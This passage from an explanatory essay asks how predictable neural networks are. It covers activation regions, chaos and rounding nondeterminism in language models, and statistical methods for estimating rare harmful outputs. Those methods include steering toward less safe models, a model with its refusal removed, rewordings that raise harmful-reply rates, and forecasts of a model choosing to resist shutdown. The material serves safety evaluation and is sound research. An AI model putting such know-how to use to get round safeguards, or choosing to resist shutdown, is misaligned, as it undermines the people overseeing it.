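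A network can have many regions and still be easy to predict. The ten-weight network has four activation regions, depending on whether the first number is positive and whether the second is larger, but one formula gives the logits in all four. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of a region in the research literature that can give different counts. One example network with six hidden units has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition.

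They also proved that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under each of these definitions, even for networks with a single hidden layer. Even an exact count would not show how a network behaves, since the original and altered ten-weight networks have the same four activation regions but often give different answers.

### Averages over many weights

Random testing misses the aligned change because random effects tend to cancel. The same cancellation makes averages predictable. The average of n independent random numbers varies 1/√n as much as a single number does, so an average of 10,000 varies 1/100 as much.

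Before training, a neural network's weights are random, so each unit makes a small random contribution to the sums in the next layer. The more units there are, the closer these sums come to following a bell curve, and we can calculate the curve's spread without running the network. The distribution of the outputs therefore becomes more predictable as the network gets wider, even though the individual weights are unpredictable.

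Theories of very wide networks extend such results to training, as long as training moves each weight only slightly. Hanin and Rolnick believe, though they have not checked every detail, that one condition for their bound on regions holds throughout training in such networks. These theories are less reliable when training changes the weights substantially. Training adjusts the weights together, so their contributions are no longer independent and may add up instead of cancelling.

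Some averages of a trained model remain predictable. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, could estimate the loss from a model's size. Particular abilities can be much harder to forecast. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic noted that a model's loss can improve smoothly while some abilities appear abruptly.

Simple arithmetic shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. The model completes the task 1.2% of the time if that probability is 0.8, 12% if it is 0.9, and 36% if it is 0.95. The improvement would look sudden to somebody who recorded only completed tasks, but they could have predicted it by tracking accuracy on individual tokens. The overall loss would be less helpful, because these tokens are only a tiny part of the text it averages over.

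### Outputs on unusual inputs

Networks can also be fairly predictable on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that as inputs become more unusual, a network's outputs often move towards a constant. This constant is close to the best single answer the network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

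They tested this on eight datasets, including blurred or noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects, and text. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, they trained a separate small model to tell those inputs apart from the training data. The more easily the small model could do this, the closer the main network's outputs tended to be to the constant.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the activations. Training tunes a network's weights to a limited set of directions in which the activations for familiar inputs vary. The activations for unusual inputs lie partly outside these directions, so they shrink as they pass through the later layers. The biases, which are the same for every input, then largely determine the output.

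A developer can use this to decide in advance how a network will respond to strange inputs. In one experiment, a network could either assign an image to one of ten classes or decline to answer. A correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining scored 0. If the network ignored the image, choosing any class would score an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so declining would be best. Kang and colleagues trained the network to predict these scores, and it declined more often as they added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the correct class, almost never declined, because declining was never the correct answer in its training data.

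The tendency has exceptions, and Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify when it will hold. One exception is adversarial inputs, which fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that a short search from random noise can reach an image that the network classifies with high confidence. A network will often respond cautiously to a strange image that wasn't chosen to fool it, but an attacker can search for one that gets a confident answer. It is also unclear how far the result applies to chatbots, since the text models in these experiments were small classifiers that did not generate replies.

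## Whether neural networks are chaotic systems

Another common explanation for why networks are hard to predict is that they are chaotic, like the weather. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting state grows until the forecast is worthless, even if the forecaster knows the rules exactly. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, argue that computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and that a language model's chaotic dynamics amplify these differences into different text. They report no measurements of their own, but other researchers have made some.

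### Exponential separation

Definitions of chaos vary a little but usually require three things. The rules must be deterministic, so a given state always leads to the same next state. The motion must be bounded, meaning it stays within a limited range. Nearby states must move apart exponentially, so a small gap between them grows by the same factor per step on average.

The rule x → 2x doubles any gap, but it isn't chaotic because x grows without limit. The error always stays the same fraction of x, so forecasts remain useful. The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), is chaotic. It keeps any number between 0 and 1 within that range, and two starting values that differ by 0.001 soon give quite different results:

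| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |

The growth is uneven because the slope of the map is 4 − 8x, so a step multiplies a small gap by almost 4 when x is near 0 or 1 and nearly closes it when x is near ½. On average, the error doubles with each step. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. Eight doublings of 0.001 give 0.256, close to the gap in the table.

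The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate of this growth. For a map f of a single number, it is the long-run average of ln|f′(x)| over the values that x takes. Nearby states separate if λ is positive and converge if it is negative. For the logistic map, λ = ln 2, or about 0.693 per step.

The exponent also gives the forecast horizon, which is the number of steps before an initial error δ grows to the largest error we can tolerate, Δ:

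horizon ≈ ln(Δ/δ) / λ

If δ is 10⁻¹⁰ and Δ is 1, the horizon is 23.03/0.693, or about 33 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely adds only ten steps.

This difficulty differs from the computational irreducibility Wolfram describes. The logistic map has a shortcut, because the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ₀), where θ₀ is the starting angle. The formula gives the value at step one million without computing the earlier steps, but using it would require knowing θ₀ to about a million binary digits, and no measurement is that precise.

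### Weather and climate

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz repeated part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which showed three decimal places, although the computer had stored six. The new run followed the old one at first, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other. In 1963 he published a simpler system of three equations in which small differences in the starting values also grow into large ones.

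Chaos limits forecasts of a particular day's weather much more than forecasts of climate, the pattern of weather over many years. We can't say whether the logistic map will be below 0.1 on step 100 if we know the starting value to only ten digits. But from almost any starting value, the map is below 0.1 on about 20% of steps in the long run. This long-run share is easy to forecast because it doesn't depend on exactly where the system started.

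Chaos therefore doesn't make every prediction hard. Even if a chatbot were chaotic, someone might be able to estimate how often it would reveal a password. As with climate, the estimate would hold only while the conditions behind it, including the input distribution, stayed the same.

### Layers as time steps

The weather changes over time, but a neural network has no built-in time variable, so we have to decide what counts as a time step. We could treat each layer as a step.

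Research on random networks supports the comparison between neural networks and chaotic systems. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers showed that large recurrent networks with random weights become chaotic when the weights exceed a critical strength. In 2016 Poole and colleagues described a similar transition in deep networks, with layers in place of time steps.

To see where the transition comes from, suppose each layer has n units, no biases, and random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation g/√n. The activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1 at zero. If two inputs differ slightly, each unit adds up n small differences with random signs, so their total grows only as √n. The 1/√n factor in the weights cancels this growth, leaving a gap about g times as large as before.

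If g is below 1, the gap shrinks at every layer and all inputs end up with almost the same activations. If g is above 1, small gaps grow, although the flat ends of the tanh curve slow the growth and keep the activations bounded. Over 32 layers, a factor of 1.2 per layer would make a gap 342 times as large, and a factor of 0.8 would shrink it to less than a thousandth of its size.

These results describe networks with random weights, and training changes the weights. To study a trained model, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, adapted the Lyapunov exponent. They concede that a model has a limited number of layers and that each layer applies a different rule, so they use a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" between layers m and n:

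λ = ln(gap at layer n / gap at layer m) / (n − m)

Researchers gave Qwen2-14B, a model with 40 layers, the sentence "Cats are animals", changed one activation slightly and measured the effect on the next layer. The effects mostly shrank in early layers and grew in later ones. They concluded that the later layers contain chaotic regions.

This doesn't follow, because the activations also grow. Li and colleagues found that the token vectors lengthened by about 8% per layer from layer 10 to layer 38. A gap that grew by 8% per layer would stay the same fraction of the vector, as with the rule x → 2x. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) changed the last input vector and compared how fast the change and the vectors grew. The rates were nearly equal in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. In two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, the vectors grew much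 faster, so the change became an ever smaller fraction of them.

A forward pass is also too short for most tiny errors to become large. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) calculated that when Llama-3.1-8B is given the prompt "The capital of France is", a small change to the input in the most sensitive direction produces a change about 615 times as large in the final activations. Over 32 layers, this is an average factor of 1.22 per layer. At that rate, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ would need about 115 layers to reach 1.

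### How rounding can change the text

The other possible time step is the generation of one token. With this step, small differences caused by rounding sometimes lead to large ones, even at temperature zero.

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the result. If it kept three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, because each 0.4 would be lost to rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. On a graphics processor, the order of addition depends partly on the shape of the matrices being multiplied. Companies usually process several users' requests together in a batch, so other people's requests can change that shape, which can affect the rounding in a user's reply.

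In September 2025 Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab traced differing outputs to this dependence on the batch. They remedied it with processor routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit formats also reduces the differences, but it needs more memory.

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much the text varies. Nicholson sent each prompt to two models 20 or 30 times at temperature zero and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. The average was 0.24 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Identical answers every time would have given 0.03 to 0.05. At temperature 0.7 both models scored 0.99, but random sampling explains that without chaos.

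In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked at the probabilities behind such differences. They ran each test prompt 50 times in batches with other prompts, and compared the runs only up to the point where their texts diverged. The probability varied by less than 0.01% across the runs for about 90% of the leading candidate tokens, but the variation reached 5% for about 1% of them.

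Rounding disturbed the logits by similar amounts everywhere, but the softmax function made some of these disturbances matter more than others. If only two tokens have a realistic chance and one has probability p, then for small changes:

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × change in the difference between the logits

A change of 0.04 in the logit difference shifts a probability of 0.5 by 0.01, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.0004. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found significant variation when a token's probability was between about 0.2 and 0.8, and very little when it was near 0 or 1. The variation increased with batch size but was similar across four models and four types of processor. It was also similar across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

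They suggest that a single run might therefore be enough to estimate how reproducible a reply is, since its probabilities show where two tokens were almost equally likely. They have not tested this, but it would be a useful prediction to make from a trace.

Once greedy decoding picks a different token, every later forward pass processes a different text, and the two runs can diverge. This resembles Lorenz's rerun, but the divergence arises differently.

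In a chaotic system, the error keeps growing from step to step. In greedy decoding, the chosen token passes a rounding error on to later steps only if the error changed the choice. If this happened at one token in 10,000, two runs of a thousand-token reply would match in full about 90% of the time. Rounding errors a thousand times smaller would change the choice only when tokens were about a thousand times closer to a tie. Such ties should be about a thousand times rarer, so the runs would typically agree for a thousand times as long. In the logistic map, the same improvement in precision extends the agreement by only ten steps.

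### Erratic results near a tie

Islam and colleagues studied the effects of rounding within one forward pass by making changes of different sizes to the vectors that represent the prompt. They found three regimes. The smallest changes disappeared in rounding and left the final activations exactly the same. On the prompt about France, this regime ended at a change of about 10⁻¹⁰ in almost every direction. Slightly larger changes altered the rounding and produced erratic jumps, in a regime they call chaotic. The effects of much larger changes, such as 0.1, depended mainly on how sensitive the model was in the direction of the change.

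They measured the jumps by moving the input in tiny steps and dividing the change in the final activations by the size of the step. For Llama-3.1-8B, the median ratio was zero on two sets of 100 prompts, but the averages were about 4 million and 9 million, mainly because the steps were so small. On the set of harmful requests, the final activations moved by at most about 0.0001. The most probable token led the runner-up by 0.6175 logits, both on average and at the smallest, so the jumps had almost no effect on the choice of token.

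Islam and colleagues adjusted an input until the top two tokens were almost equally probable, then tested a grid of inputs only 10⁻¹⁰ apart. About 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens, and the grid split into around 800 patches with the same top token within each. Nobody could predict the top token at a given point without repeating the exact arithmetic. But the two tokens had almost equal probabilities across the whole grid, so a forecast of the probabilities would have been very accurate.

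The erratic behaviour came from rounding, not from the function the weights define. When Islam and colleagues estimated the sensitivity in one direction from a single pair of runs, they got more than 900. Averaging over 100 runs with a little random noise added gave an estimate near 600, close to the calculated value of 615. Higher-precision arithmetic moved the erratic regime to smaller changes but did not remove it.

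These experiments show that rounding can decide a near-tie. They don't establish a positive Lyapunov exponent for text generation, because they cover one forward pass rather than repeated steps. Islam and colleagues also propose that rounding explains many failures in systems of several cooperating AI agents, but they didn't test one.

### A feedback loop with positive Lyapunov exponents

Jones found stronger evidence of chaos after changing what the model feeds back to itself. Ordinarily, the program picks one token and discards the other probabilities. Jones instead fed back an average of the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

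new state = sum over all tokens of (probability × embedding)

Some recent reasoning methods, such as Soft Thinking, feed back similar averages. In Jones's loop, the prompt stays fixed and each new average replaces the last, so the state always has the same size, which is 896 numbers in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The rule is deterministic, and the motion is bounded because an average of the embeddings cannot lie outside their range. The loop also never picks a single token, a step that would remove small differences.

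In this model, the growth of a small difference in one step depends on three factors multiplied together:

(1 / temperature) × (spread of the embeddings of likely tokens) × (sensitivity of the network)

If one token has nearly all the probability, the spread is close to zero and differences disappear. If several tokens compete, a small change in the logits can change the average a lot. Fu and colleagues measured this same effect of softmax. At very high temperatures, the first factor is so small that the loop always settles into a single state.

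Jones varied the temperature and also steered the models by adding a fixed vector to their activations. At some settings the loop repeated itself, and the most probable tokens spelled out text such as "is it is it". At others, nearby states separated exponentially. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of the 14 models he tested this way. The largest exponents he found in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were between 0.30 and 0.88 per step. At those rates, a difference of 10⁻⁶ grows to order one in roughly 15 to 50 steps.

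The exponents come from runs of limited length, and some apparent chaos was temporary. In a random sample of 192 settings that Jones had classed as chaotic in one region, 143 were still chaotic after 100,000 steps. The others settled into repetition.

Jones then tested whether chaos determined the effect of rounding. In the smallest model, he ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. With 64-bit arithmetic, the two runs eventually differed in their most probable tokens for 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs also separated at about the time expected from their exponents. When he kept the matrix shapes the same, the two runs matched in every digit, even for the chaotic loops.

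The contrast largely disappeared in bfloat16, a 16-bit format often used to run language models. Almost all the loops, including the periodic ones, separated by more than 1% within one or two steps. A single rounding error in this format can be as large as 0.4%, and an error of that size only has to grow two and a half times to reach 1%.

### What can be predicted in a chaotic loop

Jones could also predict some features of the loop from the network's derivatives. At certain settings a repeating pattern disappears. Just beyond such a setting, the state still slows down near the place where the pattern used to be, and it takes many steps to get past. Jones described this passage with the equation:

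u′ = u + aε + bu²

Here u is the position along the direction of slow movement, u′ is its value after one round of the vanished pattern, and ε is the distance from the setting where the pattern disappeared. The numbers a and b are calculated from the network's derivatives. When u and ε are small, u barely changes in each round.

For the vanished "is it" pattern, the equation predicted a passage of 71 rounds when ε was 0.00001 and 14 rounds when it was 0.0001. The network took exactly that long both times. Jones then found four more settings of this kind and recorded his forecasts before running the tests. Out of 48 passages, 42 came within one round of the forecast. All six misses were at one setting, where the passages were 3% to 5% shorter than predicted. He had tried two versions of the forecast, and 41 passages came within one round if we count only the version he had named as the main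 one for each set of tests.

Some predictions did not require the network's derivatives. In many simple chaotic systems, a repeating pattern doubles in length again and again as a setting changes, and the change in the setting between doublings shrinks each time by a ratio that approaches 4.6692. Mitchell Feigenbaum discovered this constant in the 1970s. The last ratio Jones measured in one sequence was 4.6688.

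Jones is the preprint's only author, and AI agents wrote and ran the code under his direction, so independent replication would be valuable. He says that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system, and he doesn't claim that it is chaotic in the same sense.

His tests on mathematics problems suggest that this distinction matters in practice. With Soft Thinking, reducing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 21% of 256 school-level problems, compared with 2.3% for ordinary greedy reasoning. However, the averaged embeddings may not be the main cause of the instability. Soft Thinking solved less than a third of the problems, compared with 89% for ordinary reasoning, and it was almost as unstable when it fed back only the most probable token.

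Jones also tested three models built for reasoning, using ordinary sampled tokens and the same random draws in both runs. Regrouping the batches changed between 10% and 22% of their answers, but no answer changed on the 477 problems where both runs finished within the length limit. The rate for completed reasoning is uncertain, because 17% of one model's sampled answers still changed when Jones gave it a longer limit.

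### Whether language models "are chaotic systems"

Li and colleagues go further than Jones and conclude that large language models are chaotic systems. They also attribute the models' ability to reason to chaos. In their main test, they set the smallest activations in every layer of Qwen2-14B to zero. When they did this to 5% of the activations, accuracy on a large set of multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%.

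This is a surprising loss, but it doesn't demonstrate chaos. A test of sensitivity to the starting state should change the state once and then let the system run unaltered. Li and colleagues intervened at every layer, so they also changed the system's rules. Addition isn't chaotic, but an accountant who dropped the pennies from every intermediate total would also get many wrong answers.

They also define a Lyapunov exponent for text generation, in which a tiny change to the prompt's embeddings should grow as the model writes, but they report no values for it. Under greedy decoding, a small enough change would leave every chosen token the same unless two tokens were exactly tied, so the difference would not grow.

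Jones looked for a connection between chaos and accuracy in ordinary sampled answers to multiplication problems. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose feedback loops were chaotic. The gap vanished after he controlled for problem difficulty. The result covers only one kind of task, but it doesn't support the idea that chaos produces reasoning.

There is therefore good evidence of chaos in one unusual feedback loop, but only weak evidence of it in language models in general. The comparison with the weather also fails in several ways.

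A network's depth limits how far an error can grow between choices of token, whereas the atmosphere has no comparable limit. To save work, programs reuse some stored activations from earlier tokens, and these can contain rounding errors. But information always moves from earlier layers to later ones, so as long as the tokens stay the same, an error passes through at most 32 layers in a 32-layer model, however long the text is.

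The choice of token then removes most small differences. If the leading token is ahead by 0.6 in logits, an error of less than 0.3 in each logit can't change a greedy choice. Jones found that text could even be periodic when the state behind it was chaotic. In 65 of the 182 chaotic loops he identified in one series of tests, the most probable token followed an exactly repeating pattern for all 2,000 steps. A reader could have predicted that text from the pattern, although the probabilities never settled into a repeating cycle.

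The comparison with the weather is less clear because a text grows with every token, while the weather's state always has the same form. A changed token stays in the text, but so does the unchanged part, including the prompt, which may keep two runs on the same subject. More memory does not necessarily prevent chaos, though. When Jones let Qwen2.5-7B read the last 8 or 16 averaged embeddings, the loop was chaotic at more than four-fifths of the temperatures he tested, compared with a third when it read only one.

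In practice, people call a system chaotic if nearby states separate quickly over the period they care about. A language model with a limited context window could therefore count as chaotic, even though greedy decoding must eventually stop or repeat itself. The logistic map also eventually repeats itself on a computer, which can store only finitely many numbers, and people still call it chaotic.

The most important difference from the weather is that we can know a network's starting state exactly. Meteorologists can't measure every movement of the air or rerun past weather, but an engineer who has the weights and the prompt can copy both exactly. If she also fixes the order of the arithmetic and any random draws, a second run will give the same output. Jones's matching runs show that this works even for chaotic loops.

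Chaos becomes a problem when someone forecasts from an approximate description of the state. Jones points out that even a complete account of one forward pass would not predict a long chaotic run if it summarized the state with only a few features. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.3 per step, a description accurate to 1% would be useful for about 15 steps. A full trace has no such error but is far too large for a person to understand.

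### Unpredictability without chaos

People can fail to foresee what a network will do on an untested prompt even if small errors don't grow. Suppose a program stores a random yes-or-no answer for each of a million numbers. Someone who has seen 999,999 of the answers still can't work out the last one, although looking it up takes only an instant. The program is unpredictable because its answers follow no rule, and it has no sequence of steps in which an error could build up.

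The altered ten-weight network follows a simple rule and is not sensitive to small input errors. Its logits are the distance between the two input numbers and the negative of that distance, so an error of 0.01 in each number changes a logit by at most 0.02. Yet its trace on (3, 5) did not show that it would get (5, 3) wrong, and measuring the first pair more precisely would not have helped.

A system can be very sensitive to small changes without being chaotic. An adversarial change to an image has a large effect because many small contributions add up in one forward pass, so the change doesn't have to grow over time.

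A company worried about how its chatbot will respond to an untested message is usually in the position of someone who has seen only (3, 5). It would need a rule that covers the new message, or a good reason to believe that the message resembles ones already tested, and measuring old conversations more precisely would not help.

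## Estimating how often a behaviour will occur

The company that worries about its password can estimate how often the chatbot will leak it by running the chatbot on a sample of messages and counting the leaks. This doesn't require a rule that covers every message. Computing the exact frequency can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, but estimating it often takes far less work.

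### What a sample can establish

If each message independently has probability p of causing a leak, the probability of at least one leak in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% when n = 1/p. A one-in-a-million leak therefore takes about a million messages to appear, and three million to appear with 95% probability. Measuring its rate to within about 10% takes about 100 million messages, because the typical relative error after n messages is about 1/√(np).

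If a test finds no leaks in n messages, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate p is about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time. After 3,000 messages without a leak, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than one message in 1,000 causes one. At a million messages a month, there could still be up to 1,000 leaks a month.

Both rules apply only to the distribution the sample came from. A test on a million pairs in ascending order would put the altered ten-weight network's error rate below three in a million, although the network gets every pair in descending order wrong.

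Chance also enters through the random sampling of tokens, so the same message can lead to a safe reply on one run and a harmful one on the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to trick them. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

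A separate model judged these replies. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests even if every reply were safe, so the true shares may be lower. Even so, one reply per request is too few to measure a small risk.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

A test without failures can still contain information about how close the model came to failing. Two messages may both get safe replies, although one had a 1% chance of causing a leak and the other a chance of one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast what will happen with many more queries than they test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled reply to it shows the behaviour. Their method has five steps:

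1. Draw test queries from the distribution expected after release, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S = a × s + b, where S is the share of queries that score above s.
4. To forecast for n queries, find the score that only one query in n should exceed. Setting S = 1/n gives s = −(ln n + b)/a.
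5. Convert this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−s)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a distribution approach one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which ln S falls along a nearly straight line at high scores.

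This implies that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose only one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001, and only one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying this factor twice more gives forecasts for larger numbers of queries:

| Queries | −ln p | p for the worst query |
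|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 0.02 |

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, each query asking how to make the substance. They measured the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, so a single forward pass gives it, however small it is. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic had developed them from.

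The tail method used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by factors of thousands. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

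The probability of one fixed sentence is only a rough guide to the danger, because a model can give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword that would indicate such instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed one half.

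They also tried to forecast misaligned choices, such as a model answering a multiple-choice question by choosing to resist being switched off. Here the queries were different instructions about the model's job and personality. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the test sample made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

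A company may care more about whether any leak will happen than about its most dangerous message. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 10,000 messages has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 63%, although no single message looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20.

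All these forecasts assume that test queries and later ones come from the same distribution, which won't be true if an attacker adapts to the model's replies. They also depend on only ten scores, so an unrepresentative test sample can shift the line considerably. A small sample may also not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues think that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six powers of ten, and their tests covered about three.

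### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling makes rare failures easier to measure by drawing replies from a second model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. With k sampled replies, x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is:

(1/k) × sum over all replies of [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

P(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving the reply, and Q(xᵢ) is the second model's. The term h(xᵢ) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

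Suppose only one harmful reply is possible, and its probability is 0.0001 under the original model and 0.2 under the second. About 100 of 500 replies from the second model will be harmful. Each counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a reply, so together they count as 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct answer of 0.0001. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

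The estimate is right on average as long as the second model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. For the estimate to be precise, the second model must also produce those replies in proportions similar to the original's. If most of the original's harmful replies take a form that the second model rarely uses, a typical sample will miss them and give an estimate that is too low.

Angell and colleagues make the less safe model by altering the original's activations. They average the activations at one layer over a set of unsafe examples, subtract the average over a set of safe ones, and add the difference to the model's activations as it writes. Adding more of this difference makes harm more common but also makes the model less like the original. To limit this, they blend the two models' token probabilities, or let the altered model write only the first few tokens before the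 original takes over. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around 0.0001. The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason before they answer.

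Estimates that needed less computation made it possible to test how much wording matters. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways, without trying to get round the safety training. Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful reply to a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for one of the rewordings. A very low estimate for one message therefore gives little assurance about other messages with the same meaning.

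Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the highest risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. This was a fairly easy test because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and the random split put versions of nearly every request in both groups.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a less safe model in another way. They took Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with its tendency to refuse removed, and created a series of models in between:

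logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × altered logits

Setting α = 0 gives the altered model, and α = 1 gives the original. They found that the logarithm of the rate at which a model complied with a harmful request fell roughly linearly as α rose. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.7, 1% at 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.9, the forecast for the original model is 0.01%. The linear trend is not guaranteed, and they warn that it may not hold in other settings.

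They tested this on requests that the original model refused 100 times out of 100, trying to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. The test shows that the method can rank requests by risk roughly correctly, which is easier than estimating each probability correctly.

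### Searching for rare inputs

Angell and colleagues hold the message fixed and ask how often the replies will be harmful. Wu and Hilton's earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), covers the opposite case, in which the input varies and the output is deterministic. They studied how often a small language model would choose a particular token under greedy decoding, given an exactly specified input distribution.

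Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare token, then corrects for the bias the search introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's logits and uses it to estimate how often the token would have the highest logit, even if it never did in the sample. In a comparison, both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation.

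Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined where these methods fail for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the input search often finds no examples and so gives an estimate of zero. The best extrapolation method avoids this by splitting each activation vector into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs. This turns n vectors into n² candidates, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be, and it tends to overestimate the probabilities.

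Parulekar and Liu's alternative reaches a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. One can take 1,000 samples, keep the 100 closest to the behaviour, and generate new samples at least as close as the worst of those. After six rounds, one has samples of an event that ordinary sampling would almost never have found. Parulekar and Liu do this with activations instead of text. When they penalized high and low estimates about equally, their method beat the best earlier one on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When they penalized low estimates much more than high ones, the earlier method sometimes did better because its errors were too high rather than too low.

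Sampling in stages also works without access to the weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied it to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how often prompts lead to extremely long replies. As few as 200 evaluations were enough. But they made their prompts by using another model's embeddings to turn random numbers into tokens, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different model for this step. The method can estimate how often very rare events occur, but only under the chosen distribution of prompts, and they warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

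### Deducing a frequency from the weights

All these methods extrapolate from sampled cases to unseen ones. A mechanistic estimate of a network's behaviour is instead derived from the network's weights, and does not depend on unseen inputs resembling tested ones.

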